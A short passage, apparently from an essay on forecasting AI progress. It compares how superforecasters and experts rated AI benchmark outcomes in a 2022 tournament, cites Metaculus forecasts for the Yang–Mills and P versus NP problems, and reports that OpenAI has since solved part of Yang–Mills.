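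The 2022 tournament offers a fairer sample because its organisers chose the questions in advance. On four of its AI benchmarks (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad), superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. So the underestimate of AI's mathematical progress wasn't only a result of choosing questions in hindsight. However, three of the four questions measured closely related skills, and all four forecasts date from the same few months.

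The Millennium problems that remain open will be a less selective test of forecasts. In November 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast for a solution was May 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem and September 2072 for P versus NP. OpenAI has since solved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem.
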